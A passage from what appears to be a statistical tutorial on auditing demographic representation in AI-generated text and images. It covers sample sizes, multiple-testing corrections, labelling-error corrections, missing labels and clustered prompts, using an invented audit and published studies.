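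2. Otherwise, find the composition that fits the data best among those whose distance from the reference is exactly the tolerance.
3. Simulate many batches from that composition and calculate the distance for each.
4. Pass the model if its observed distance is smaller than 95% of the simulated ones.

At a tolerance of 10 points, the best-fitting composition for the invented audit has 70% in group A, with the other groups reduced in proportion. With 200 profiles, the model passes only if the observed distance is below about 6 points, so it fails at 7.0. With 2,000 profiles, the cut-off is about 8 points, so the model passes. Bastian and colleagues found that the test can be slightly too strict when some groups exactly match their reference shares.

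### What a tolerance costs in outputs

Computer scientists have worked out how many outputs these tests need as the number of cells, k, grows. For a fixed distance to detect, about √k outputs are enough to test exact equality. Testing with a substantial tolerance, such as accepting anything up to half the distance that the test must reject, takes about k ÷ log k. Canonne and Wimmer (2021), in *Identity testing under label mismatch*, give the same two rates. Canonne, Jain and colleagues found what happens in between. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of outputs is

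√k ÷ ε₂² + (k ÷ log k) × max(ε₁ ÷ ε₂², (ε₁ ÷ ε₂²)²)

Here ε₁ is the largest distance the test should accept and ε₂ is the smallest it should reject, both measured as twice the TVD. With no tolerance, ε₁ is zero and only the first term remains. A very small tolerance adds almost nothing to the number of outputs needed.

Testing whether the outputs match the reference distribution exactly takes fewer outputs than testing whether they match it within a tolerance. To reject an exact match, the auditor only needs to detect that the counts vary more than chance would explain. Many small deviations can add up to show this, even if no single cell has enough outputs to estimate its share. A test with a tolerance has to establish how large the distance is, which takes almost as many outputs as estimating it.

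| Cells (k) | √k | k ÷ ln k |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 204 | 14 | 38 |
| 2,754 | 52 | 348 |

These figures show how the required number of outputs grows with the number of cells, but they are not sample sizes, because the theory leaves out constant factors. With five ethnic groups, the difference between testing equality and testing a tolerance is too small to matter, and the outcome depends much more on how close the true distance is to the tolerance. The difference begins to matter with a few hundred cells. With the 2,754 cells that Song and Hong obtained from single years of age, an auditor might need several times as many outputs to test a tolerance as to test equality, and could need far fewer by using broader age groups. If the reference is itself a sample, even testing equality over k cells takes about k^(2/3) samples each from the model and the reference when the distance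 to detect is large.

### Choosing the number of outputs

For a single share and a known reference, the number of outputs needed is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² ÷ (q − p)²

where p is the reference share and q is the true share that the auditor wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power. If the reference is 50% women and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 45%, the calculation is (0.980 + 0.418)² ÷ 0.05², or about 780 outputs.

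When both shares come from samples, the variance of the difference roughly doubles, and so does the number of outputs needed on each side. Detecting the same five-point fall between two versions of a model takes about 1,560 outputs from each, or more than 3,100 in total. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used standard software to plan a comparison between 50% and 57% and got 796 observations per condition, within one or two of the number this method gives. The paper treats the figure as a rough guide because the calculation assumes independent observations. Dependence among outputs usually raises the number needed.

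The number of outputs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a one-point fall from 50% takes about 19,600 outputs, 25 times as many as a five-point fall. A small group can need a large sample even if the relative change in its share is large. If the invented model's true share of group E were 1%, half the census figure, the auditor would need about 1,280 profiles to detect the shortfall with 80% power. With 200 profiles, the auditor would detect a shortfall using the exact binomial test only if group E were missing, which would happen in about 13% of batches.

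### Intervals for rare groups

The usual confidence interval, the observed share plus or minus two standard errors, is unreliable for small counts. For group E it runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, but a share cannot be negative. An exact interval, calculated from binomial probabilities, runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. The two observed profiles could therefore come from a model that almost never generates members of the group or from one that overrepresents it.

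If a group doesn't appear at all, the standard error is zero and the usual interval shrinks to a single point. The auditor can instead find the largest true share that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing no examples. For 100 outputs, that means solving (1 − share)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives 3.0%. The *rule of three* approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of outputs. Finding nobody from group E in 100 profiles would therefore not show that the group was below its 2% census share, and the auditor would need about 150 profiles with nobody from the group to show that.

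A group's absence from the outputs can be informative when the sample is large. Four of the eight generators that Wei and colleagues tested produced no young Black women in 1,000 images each. By the rule of three, the true share for each of these four models is probably below 0.3%, if the labels are right. Wei and colleagues would have expected about 5.3% if age, sex and race were unrelated.

### Many tests at once

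An audit often covers many prompts, groups and models, and every test adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests and no drift anywhere, there is a 40% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 5%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. In the invented audit, group A's p-value of 4.3% is one of five, so the corrected threshold is 1% and the result is not significant. This agrees with the chi-square test, and the correction accounts for picking the largest gap after seeing the results. Some studies run an overall test first and examine individual differences only if it is significant. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) did so before comparing the programs language models wrote for 18 personas with those they wrote for a neutral prompt, and it applied three corrections to the individual comparisons.

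Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which can be too strict when an auditor screens many prompts. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected fraction of flagged results that are false alarms. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value's limit is its rank divided by the number of tests, times the chosen rate. The auditor then flags the largest p-value within its limit and all those ranked before it.

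Suppose the invented audit covered ten prompts, each with its own batch of 200 profiles, and the original prompt ranked eighth. With a false discovery rate of 5%, the limits rise in steps of 0.005.

| Rank | Invented p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
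| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.050 | No |

The third p-value is above its limit, but the auditor still flags that prompt because the fifth p-value is within its limit. The procedure flags five prompts, compared with six without a correction and two with Bonferroni.

Wei and colleagues did not correct their 24 tests for multiple comparisons, but doing so would make little difference. The 22 smallest p-values are below 10⁻¹⁵. The Kolors gender result (p = 0.026) ranks 23rd, and it remains significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, where its limit is 0.048, but not under Bonferroni, where the threshold is 0.002.

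*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) combines this idea with a tolerance, flagging only groups whose disparity exceeds a stated amount. It argues that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying that a system performs well, so controlling the false discovery rate is enough for flagging. Tang and colleagues also combine their certification test with Benjamini–Hochberg when the groups do not overlap.

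Stricter thresholds reduce power, so each test needs more outputs, but the number needed grows far more slowly than the threshold shrinks. A Bonferroni correction for 100 tests lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.05%. The number of outputs needed to detect a fall from 50% to 45% rises from about 780 to about 1,860 per test. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the increase can be even smaller when there are many cells. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tested 30 to 190 possible sources of bias per model, reports that 1,000 to 2,000 pairs of inputs were enough to reliably detect effects of about 4 to 5 percentage points after a Bonferroni correction.

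### Caste and religion in generated Indian stories

Small groups and many tests both affect the results in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half the prompts asked it to mention caste where relevant, and the researchers used the other half to study religion. Each combination of ritual, state and prompt produced 100 stories. The researchers labelled the stories by hand and used chi-square tests to compare them with 2011 census figures.

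They sorted castes into four official categories: General (the socially dominant castes), Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. With the plainest prompt, General castes exceeded their population share in birth stories in all four states, by margins ranging from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In death stories the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were significantly overrepresented in every state and for every ritual.

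The other three caste categories had correspondingly lower shares, but the shortfall of Scheduled Tribes in birth stories was not significant in Rajasthan, Tamil Nadu or Uttar Pradesh. Scheduled Tribes make up about 1% of the population in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. A model that matched the census would leave them out of 37% of batches of 100 stories, so even their complete absence could not have been significant. In Rajasthan, where they make up 13%, a shortfall would have to reach about 7 percentage points to be significant. A reader who looks only at the significance markers could conclude that the model represents this group more fairly than the others, when the test had little or no chance of detecting a shortfall.

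Faiths other than Hinduism and Islam appeared so rarely that Seth and colleagues combined them into one category for the tests. Combining them makes the chi-square approximation more reliable, but the tests then cannot show whether Christians, Sikhs or Buddhists were individually missing.

Seth and colleagues mistakenly argue that a Bonferroni correction was unnecessary because they compared each set of stories with the census only once. Using fresh stories for each test keeps the tests independent, but every test still has its own chance of a false alarm. Their caste charts show significance separately for each combination of four categories, four states, three rituals and three prompt wordings, which makes 144 comparisons. If the model had matched the census throughout, about seven would have been significant at the 5% level by chance.

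The main finding holds with or without a Bonferroni correction for 144 tests. With 100 usable stories, any gap above about 18 points would remain significant after the correction, and all the General caste gaps above are larger. Seth and colleagues report only that the p-value for the 23-point gap in Tamil Nadu is below 0.01, although a gap that size in 100 stories should give a far smaller one. The correction matters more for the smaller shifts that appeared when the prompts asked for "another" or "a different" story. Those prompts also included the model's earlier stories, so the outputs violate the chi-square test's assumption of independence.

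Pooling the birth, wedding and death stories for one state and one prompt wording could have helped with the smallest groups. With the resulting 300 stories, a model that matched the census would omit a group with a 1% share only about 5% of the time, so an absence would be evidence that the model underrepresents the group. However, the pooled figure would no longer show differences between the rituals.

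## Errors in the demographic labels

The calculations so far treated every label as correct. Suppose instead that the labeller in the invented audit recognises 98% of the profiles from group A but also assigns 10% of the other profiles to A. If the model matched the census, with 60% of its profiles in group A, the labeller would report

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 10% = 62.8%

About 95% of these labels are right, yet the model appears to overproduce group A by almost three percentage points because, in every 100 profiles, the labeller wrongly adds four to group A and wrongly removes only about one. These errors would cancel out only if group A's true share were 83%.

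This error is systematic, so generating more outputs does not reduce it. A test of group A's share at the 5% threshold would wrongly indicate drift in about 13% of audits with 200 profiles and about 73% of audits with 2,000.

An auditor who knows only the labeller's overall error rate can still bound the effect of wrong labels on the total variation distance (TVD), because they cannot change it by more than the fraction of outputs that are mislabelled. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, used the DeepFace classifier and reported a male share of 76.4%. One of its authors checked 50 of the 8,100 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. This result is compatible with an error rate as high as 14%, but the male share is 26 points above an equal share, so labelling errors alone are very unlikely to explain the gap. They could easily explain a gap of 5 points for a single occupation.

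### Correcting a single share

If the auditor knows both error rates, the calculation above can run in reverse. Let s be group A's true share, a the probability that the labeller recognises a member of A, and f the probability that it assigns someone else to A. Then

observed share = s × a + (1 − s) × f = f + s × (a − f)

and solving for s gives

s = (observed share − f) ÷ (a − f)

For the observed 67%, the corrected share is (67 − 10) ÷ (98 − 10), or 64.8%. This narrows the gap with the census from 7 percentage points to 4.8.

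Epidemiologists know this formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect diagnostic test. In their terms, a is the test's *sensitivity* and 1 − f is its *specificity*. The denominator, a − f, is called Youden's J, and it is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. Much of the recent work on the formula applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. Two examples are *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

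The correction removes bias but widens the confidence interval. Dividing by J, which is 0.88 here, raises the standard error from 3.3 to 3.8 percentage points. The 95% interval for group A becomes 57.4% to 72.2%, which includes the census share, whereas the uncorrected interval of 60.5% to 73.5% did not.

That interval is still too narrow if the error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose the auditor obtained them by checking the labeller on m₁ = 100 profiles known to be from group A and m₀ = 100 known to be from other groups. The variance of the corrected share is then approximately

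[observed × (1 − observed) ÷ n + s² × a(1 − a) ÷ m₁ + (1 − s)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀] ÷ (a − f)²

The standard error rises to 4.1 points and the interval runs from 56.7% to 72.8%. Even with unlimited outputs, the standard error would not fall below 1.6 points unless the auditor also checked more labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows how to divide the checking between the two kinds of case to make the interval as short as possible.

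A simulation can replace the variance formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On pairs with known answers, the model correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then resampled the papers under review, drew new values for these two rates from binomial distributions, and applied the correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval, which reflects uncertainty about both the data and the labeller's accuracy.

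Correcting a raw share for labelling errors can increase its typical error, an older finding from epidemiology that Fiedler (2026) cites in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In the invented audit, the two typical errors are nearly equal. If group A's true share is 64.8%, the raw share has a bias of 2.2 points and a standard error of 3.3, which combine to a typical error of 4.0 points, while the corrected share has a typical error of 4.1. With 2,000 profiles and the same 200 checks, the typical error would be 2.5 points for the raw share and 2.0 for the corrected share, so the correction would help. Correction matters most in large audits, where sampling noise is small relative to the labeller's bias.

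### Correcting several groups at once

With more than two groups, the auditor needs to know which wrong labels each group receives. A *confusion matrix* records this. The one below is for the invented labeller, with the three smallest groups merged.

| Label given | Profiles truly in A | Profiles truly in B | Profiles truly in C, D or E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 85% | 5% |
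| C, D or E | 1% | 5% | 85% |

Each row gives one equation. For example, the observed share of B is 1% of A's true share, plus 85% of B's, plus 5% of everyone else's. Solving the three equations corrects the observed shares from 67%, 15% and 18% to 64.8%, 15.7% and 19.5%. Over these three categories, the TVD from the census falls from 0.070 to 0.048.

Small groups are the hardest to correct because false labels can outnumber correct ones even when the error rate is low. Suppose the labeller correctly identifies 90% of group E's profiles and wrongly assigns 1% of all other profiles to group E. If the model never portrayed anyone from group E, the labeller would still assign about two of 200 profiles to it, which is the number the audit observed. The corrected share is therefore zero. Had the labeller found only one, the formula would have given −0.6%. A true share cannot be negative, but a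 negative estimate is a useful sign that the data cannot distinguish a rare group from an absent one.

### An experiment with hand-labelled images

In 2023, Teo and colleagues tested the long-held assumption that a reasonably accurate classifier gives a reasonably accurate estimate of a generator's demographic composition. They paid people to label about 9,000 generated faces from each of two image generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, which gave them a close approximation to each generator's true composition. They then ran four classifiers over the same images, in 30 batches of 400, and compared the results with the hand labels.

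The classifiers' estimates of gender and black-hair shares had relative errors of 4.98% to 17.13%. The smallest error came from the most accurate classifier, which correctly identified 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men. Women made up 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces, but the classifier's estimate was 61.0%, with a narrow 95% interval (60.2% to 61.8%) that excluded the true share.

Their correction, called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement), applies the formula above, using error rates from the classifier's validation data. For this classifier, it estimates the share as (61.0 − 1.7) ÷ (94.7 − 1.7), or 63.8%, with an interval of 62.9% to 64.6% that includes the true share.

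The least accurate gender classifier correctly labelled 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men. It labelled 53.2% of the generator's outputs as women, so the generator looked nearly balanced although it produced almost two women for every man. Teo and colleagues give a corrected figure of 63.6%, although their published error rates imply 62.6%. Both figures are far closer to the true share than the uncorrected 53.2%.

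Average accuracy was a poor guide to the size of the error. On images from Stable Diffusion, a classifier with 98.7% average accuracy reported 20.3% women for the prompt "an individual", while hand labeling gave 18.6%. The classifier mislabeled only 2.5% of men as women, but men made up more than 80% of the faces, so those few mistakes inflated the small share of women.

CLEAM treats the classifier's error rates as exact when computing its intervals, but the later work on language-model judges does not. Teo and colleagues also describe a version for more than two groups, but they tested only traits with two categories because they had no suitable labelled data for traits with more.

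### When the error rates do not carry over

The correction works only if the labeller makes mistakes at the same rates on the outputs as it did on the data used to check it. Teo and colleagues compared their classifiers' error rates on real photographs and generated faces. For gender and black hair, the rates never differed by more than two percentage points. But this was a favourable case, because the two generators were trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs as the classifiers. An auditor of a commercial image generator rarely has a labeller whose training data matches the generator's so closely.

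In the invented audit, the corrected share depends on how often the labeller mistakenly assigns profiles from other groups to group A. If that error rate were 5% on the model's profiles instead of 10%, the corrected share would be 66.7%; if it were 15%, the share would be 62.7%.

A common way to check a labeller on generated images is to name the group in the prompt and treat that as the true label. Wei and colleagues did this with their eight image generators, using prompts such as "a young Asian female" to produce 100 images for each combination of gender, race and age. Their classifier, FairFace, was nearly perfect on gender and rarely confused Asian and White faces, and its age errors mostly fell in the neighbouring age group. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used the same approach to compare three classifiers on 1,832 faces,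 generated from prompts such as "a group of three Black women".

Checks that compare labels with the demographics named in the prompt are easy to run, but they may overstate the labeller's accuracy. A generator prompted for an Asian woman may exaggerate the features that a classifier relies on, whereas a prompt for "a person" can produce a face that is much harder to classify. The generator may also ignore part of the prompt, in which case the check counts a correct label as an error.

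Sensitivity and specificity describe how the labeller treats members of each group, so they need not change when the groups' shares change. The probability that a profile labelled A belongs to group A does depend on those shares. For the invented labeller, it is 94% if group A's true share is 60%, but 81% if the true share is 30%. An auditor who estimated this probability on one model and applied it to another would be assuming that the groups' shares are the same in both, which is what the audit is meant to test.

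*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows the difference with a language model that judges answers. The researchers changed the proportion of good answers in the checking data to 30% or 70%, while the test data stayed at about 51%. Their method, which converts the judge's scores into predicted outcomes, was then off by 14 points in one direction or the other. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed within one point on average. When the proportions matched, their method's confidence intervals were about nine times narrower than the correction's.

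The safest check uses a random sample of the outputs. Suppose the labeller assigns 67% of 2,000 profiles to group A. The auditor reads 200 of them, chosen at random, and assigns 64% to group A, while the labeller assigned 66% of the same 200. The labeller's figure was two points too high on the sample, so the auditor subtracts two points from 67% and gets 65%. PPI++ refines this method by giving the labeller's figures less weight when they are less informative. In Fiedler's simulations, its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even with poor labellers. However, each new model needs its own hand-labelled sample.

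These corrections belong to a wider field called quantification, which estimates each group's share of a collection without having to label every member correctly. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, used its methods to check automated decisions for bias when nobody had recorded the applicants' race or sex. Two of the methods gave precise estimates for groups but classified individuals poorly. A labeller can also classify individuals well but estimate group shares poorly, as the 98.7% accurate classifier did, so an auditor should judge a labeller by how well it estimates the shares in collections whose composition is already known.

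### Using one labeller on both sides

If the reference is also a set of unlabelled outputs, such as another model's, the auditor can run the same labeller on both. Provided that the error rates are the same for each, the term f drops out when one share is subtracted from the other:

observed difference = (a − f) × true difference

The measured results for two models with the same composition will then differ only by sampling noise. A real difference keeps its direction but shrinks, to 88% of its true size in the invented audit.

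Teo and colleagues re-examined a training method that Choi and colleagues had designed to make generated faces more balanced. According to the classifier, the method reduced the majority gender's share from 72.7% to 68.0%. Correcting for the classifier's errors raised both shares by about a point, to 73.8% and 69.0%, but left the improvement almost the same. Teo and colleagues also worry that some published improvements, of 0.3% to 2.4%, are smaller than the 5% error they found in single measurements. That comparison is too harsh if the classifier made the same mistakes before and after, although the improvements could still be sampling noise.

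Labelling errors don't cancel when comparing two models if the labeller is more accurate on one model's outputs than on the other's. Suppose 60% of each model's profiles are in group A, and the labeller correctly identifies 98% of them for both models. It also wrongly assigns to A 10% of the first model's profiles outside the group and 16% of the second's. The observed shares are then 62.8% and 65.2%, a difference of 2.4 points even though the true shares are equal. Correcting both with the first model's error rates increases the difference to 2.7 points. Even if the second model's true share were 59%, its observed share would still be higher than the first's.

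Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. A language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions, and its Youden's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave the worse model the higher score with high confidence. In simulations, sharing error rates could be worse than making no correction. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing error rates, though this takes some of the work that sharing was meant to save. A labeller that changes between audits causes the same problem, because its errors no longer cancel.

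When the reference is a census, researchers cannot run the same labeller on both the model outputs and the reference. The census shares never passed through the labeller, so the labeller's full bias remains in the comparison.

### Traits without a clear boundary

Applying the same classifier to generated and real images can still produce misleading results for traits that vary by degree. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained generators that take no prompt or other instruction that could affect the results. One set was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and another on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing images. Zhang and colleagues then trained a classifier for dozens of yes-or-no traits and ran it on 10,000 generated images and on real images held back from training.

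The shares of most traits changed little from real to generated images. In CelebA, the average change was 0.71 percentage points for traits that Zhang and colleagues call "non-spectrum-based", such as wearing glasses, being bald or being male, and 3.25 points for "spectrum-based" traits, such as being young, smiling or having black hair. In DeepFashion, the averages were 0.98 and 4.73 points. Sampling error with 10,000 images could not account for the changes.

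The classifier gives each image a score and assigns a yes or no label by comparing the score with a cut-off. Most faces score clearly as male or clearly as not male, so few are near the cut-off. Scores for "young" vary continuously, and many are near the cut-off, so a slight shift in all the scores changes more "young" labels than "male" labels.

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and every score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of images above the cut-off grows by 4.0 points if the cut-off is at the centre of the curve, but by only 0.6 points if it is two standard deviations above the centre.

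The two categories are less independent of this explanation than their names suggest, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the traits by how crowded the scores were at the cut-off, without first deciding on other grounds which traits lie on a spectrum. That is why "pale skin" counts as non-spectrum-based. Their results are therefore better evidence about the classifier's scores than about the nature of the traits, and they come from only two collections of images.

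Cut-offs alone did not explain some of the differences between generators. A small diffusion model and BigGAN, an older type of generator, showed larger changes than a large diffusion model for both kinds of trait, even though BigGAN's images scored about as well on a standard quality measure.

For an audit of age or skin tone, it helps to compare the whole distribution of scores as well as the share above a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues found that the earth mover's distance between the scores of real and generated images was generally low. The auditor can also move the cut-off slightly. If this reverses the direction of the drift, the finding depends on the choice of cut-off.

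### Perceived and self-reported categories

All these corrections assume that each output has a true label. For race, that assumption is doubtful even when people do the labelling. In *EquiSteer* (2026), two people labelled 600 generated images, and they disagreed with each other on race about as often as either disagreed with the best automatic labeller. A correction based on one person's labels estimates the composition that this person would have reported, and using another person's labels could change the estimate.

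Disagreement is concentrated in certain categories. Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to classify faces. The participants identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. FairFace made similar errors, so Wei and colleagues merged the three categories into "Others". *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) develops statistical tests that allow for labelling errors in image collections, and uses a six-level medical scale of skin types. The three annotators could hardly tell the two middle types apart and rarely agreed on them, so the researchers merged those types.

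Merging makes the labels more reliable, but it can also hide real drift when errors in the merged groups cancel out.

A more basic mismatch arises when the reference is a census. People identify their own race and ethnicity on the US census, but the language model that Mucher and colleagues used as a labeller had to choose a single option for each face's "apparent race/ethnicity". The two methods could label the same person differently.

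Suppose 20% of a population identify as Hispanic, and viewers of photographs would take half of those people for White. A generator that reproduced the population's faces perfectly would appear to produce only 10% Hispanic people and too many White people, for a TVD of 0.10. The labels would correctly describe how people look, and the drift would come entirely from comparing them with how people describe themselves.

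An auditor could estimate this effect by running the labeller on photographs of people who have stated their own race, then use the resulting confusion matrix to correct the measured shares. But this correction assumes that a generator's Hispanic faces vary in appearance as much as real Hispanic people do. If the generator produces only faces that match a stereotype, the labeller will label nearly all of them as Hispanic, and the correction will overstate the group's share.

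Fabris and colleagues prefer self-reported categories because assigning a race or gender to real people from outside can itself be harmful. The people in generated images cannot report their own categories, so the alternative is to describe the measurement accurately. Wei and colleagues say that their classifier records how images encode gender visually, and *Newer Is Not Fairer* calls the same kind of label perceived gender presentation. Both studies used classifiers that offer only two genders, so non-binary people are missing from the results whatever the generator produces. A comparison with a survey that counts them would show a shortfall caused by the classifier.

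Written profiles can be labelled more reliably than images of faces when they state a character's ethnicity. A statement that a character is Hispanic is closer to a census answer than a labeller's judgement about a face is. If the labeller has to infer ethnicity from a surname or a neighbourhood, the label is again a judgement that could be wrong.

### Outputs without a label

The invented audit counted 200 labelled profiles. Suppose the auditor had generated 227 profiles to get them, and the other 27, about 12%, had no label. Group A makes up 67% of the labelled profiles, but its share of all 227 could be anywhere from 59%, if none of the 27 belonged to group A, to 71%, if all of them did.

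These bounds assume nothing about the unlabelled profiles. Their width equals the unlabelled fraction, so generating more profiles does not narrow them. The auditor also has to allow for sampling noise. In the worst case that Zheng and colleagues reported, only one character in 30 had a label, so the bounds would cover almost everything from 0% to 100%.

The same reasoning applies to the whole composition. The audit's TVD of 0.070 would fall to zero if the unlabelled profiles were about 9% group A, 48% B, 28% C, 6% D and 9% E, and would rise to about 0.11 if they all belonged to group D. The true TVD could be anywhere between, though neither extreme is likely. It is more realistic to consider how much the unlabelled profiles would have to differ from the labelled ones to change the conclusion. Group A would match its census share only if about 9% of the unlabelled profiles belonged to it,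 compared with 67% of the labelled ones. Whether that is plausible depends on why the labels are missing.

If the model refuses to write a profile, there is no person to count. The auditor can define q as the composition of the people the model portrays and report the refusal rate beside it. Bounds are then unnecessary, but the auditor can't tell from q whether the model refuses more often when it would have portrayed someone from a particular group.

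Some profiles give no sign of the person's ethnic group. An invented character may not have one at all, unlike a survey respondent who skips the question. Readers might assign a group based on their own assumptions, so the auditor should report these characters as a separate category.

The bounds are most appropriate when an output contains evidence of the person's group but the labeller failed to use it. For example, a face detector may miss a dark or partly hidden face, or a classifier may not recognise an unusual name. The auditor can then narrow the bounds by hand-labelling the missing cases, or a random sample of them if there are too many. If a person could label 20 of the 27 profiles and found 10 from group A, the bounds would narrow to 63% and 67%.

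Many audits instead leave out the unlabelled outputs, which assumes that they have the same composition as the rest. Wei and colleagues discarded every image in which their software found no face and generated replacements until they had 1,000 usable faces for each model and emotion. Replacement keeps the sample size constant but does not remove this assumption. Prompts for fearful people lost the most images, because several models often drew people covering their faces with their hands. If the models drew women that way more often than men, men would be overrepresented among the remaining fearful faces, and the face detector would cause part of the emotion's apparent effect.

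Forcing a label onto every output hides unclear cases from the count of missing labels and may turn them into labelling errors. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that its software detected a face in all 8,100 images, but it ran DeepFace with a setting that returns a gender even when the software finds no face. If the labeller can answer "cannot tell", the auditor can correct the labelled outputs for error and then calculate bounds that allow for the unlabelled ones. In the invented audit, the corrected share is 64.8% among the labelled profiles and between 57% and 69% among all 227.

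## Prompts, repeated runs and averaging

The 200 profiles in the invented audit could have come from one prompt sent 200 times, ten prompts sent 20 times each, or 200 different prompts. The earlier calculations treated the profiles as independent, so they give the same noise floor for all three designs. But outputs for the same prompt usually resemble one another more than outputs for different prompts do. Whether this similarity adds error depends on what the auditor wants the sample to represent.

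### These prompts, or prompts in general

Suppose the profiles came from ten prompts. If a company has built them into a product, the auditor may want to describe only the outputs of those prompts. Differences between the prompts are then part of the output composition q. A repeat audit would send the same ten prompts, and only the model's random choices would change.

The auditor may instead want the result to apply to all the prompts people might write when they ask for a resident of the country. The ten prompts are then a sample too. A repeat of the audit would use ten new prompts, so variation between prompts counts as error, and generating more profiles from the same ten does not remove it.

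A claim about prompts in general also requires the ten prompts to resemble what people write. A random sample from a service's usage logs would meet this condition. Ten paraphrases the auditor made up might not, and the formulas below cannot correct for that because they assume random sampling.

### The design effect

The *design effect* is the factor by which dependence among outputs inflates the variance of an estimate. With the same number of outputs for every prompt, it is

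design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between outputs for the same prompt. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, and adds that the average number per prompt is a reasonable substitute for m when the numbers differ. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative.

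The correlation ρ is the fraction of the total variance that lies between prompts. If ρ is 0, the prompts all have the same composition and the outputs are effectively independent. If ρ is 1, each prompt always produces the same group, so 20 outputs from one prompt provide no more information than a single output. In the invented audit, a ρ of 0.1 would mean that group A's true share varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

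With ten prompts, 20 profiles each and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The 200 profiles are therefore as informative as about 69 independent ones. Standard errors and the noise floor grow by a factor of √2.9, so the floor rises from 4.5 to about 7.7 points, above the observed distance of 7.0. Dividing the chi-square statistic by the design effect lowers it from 4.93 to 1.70 and raises the p-value from 0.29 to about 0.79.

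All of this applies to a claim about prompts in general. For a claim about only these ten prompts, the floor is about 4.3 points, slightly lower than the original 4.5, because sending each prompt exactly 20 times removes one source of chance variation. A distance of 7.0 points is therefore well above the floor for a claim about these ten prompts, but below the floor for a claim about prompts in general.

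The table shows how the design affects the floor for prompts in general, still with a ρ of 0.1.

| Prompts | Profiles per prompt | Design effect | Effective sample size | Noise floor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2.9 | 69 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 200 | 20.9 | 96 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 1.4 | 143 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 | 4.5 |

Spreading the original 200 profiles over 40 prompts would help more than generating ten times as many profiles from the same ten prompts. With ten prompts, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100, however many profiles the auditor generates.

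Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models that draw on cited sources name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 between outputs from the same prompt. With 20 outputs per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 outputs carried as much information as 407 independent ones. The correlation also depends on the model. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) had language models answer survey questions five times for each invented person. Answers for the same person correlated at 0.84 for a Gemini model and 0.34 for EXAONE, a Korean model, so five answers carried as much information as about 1.1 independent answers for Gemini and 2.1 for EXAONE.

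### Estimating the error from the prompts

An auditor can estimate the standard error without knowing ρ in advance. If every prompt has the same number of outputs, the estimate is the standard deviation of group A's share across prompts, divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If the ten shares had a standard deviation of 18 points, the standard error would be 5.7 points instead of 3.3.

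This is a simple case of a *clustered standard error*, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for language-model tests that contain groups of related questions. The paper describes it as a sliding scale that runs from the ordinary standard error, when outputs within a group are unrelated, to counting each group as one observation, when they are identical.

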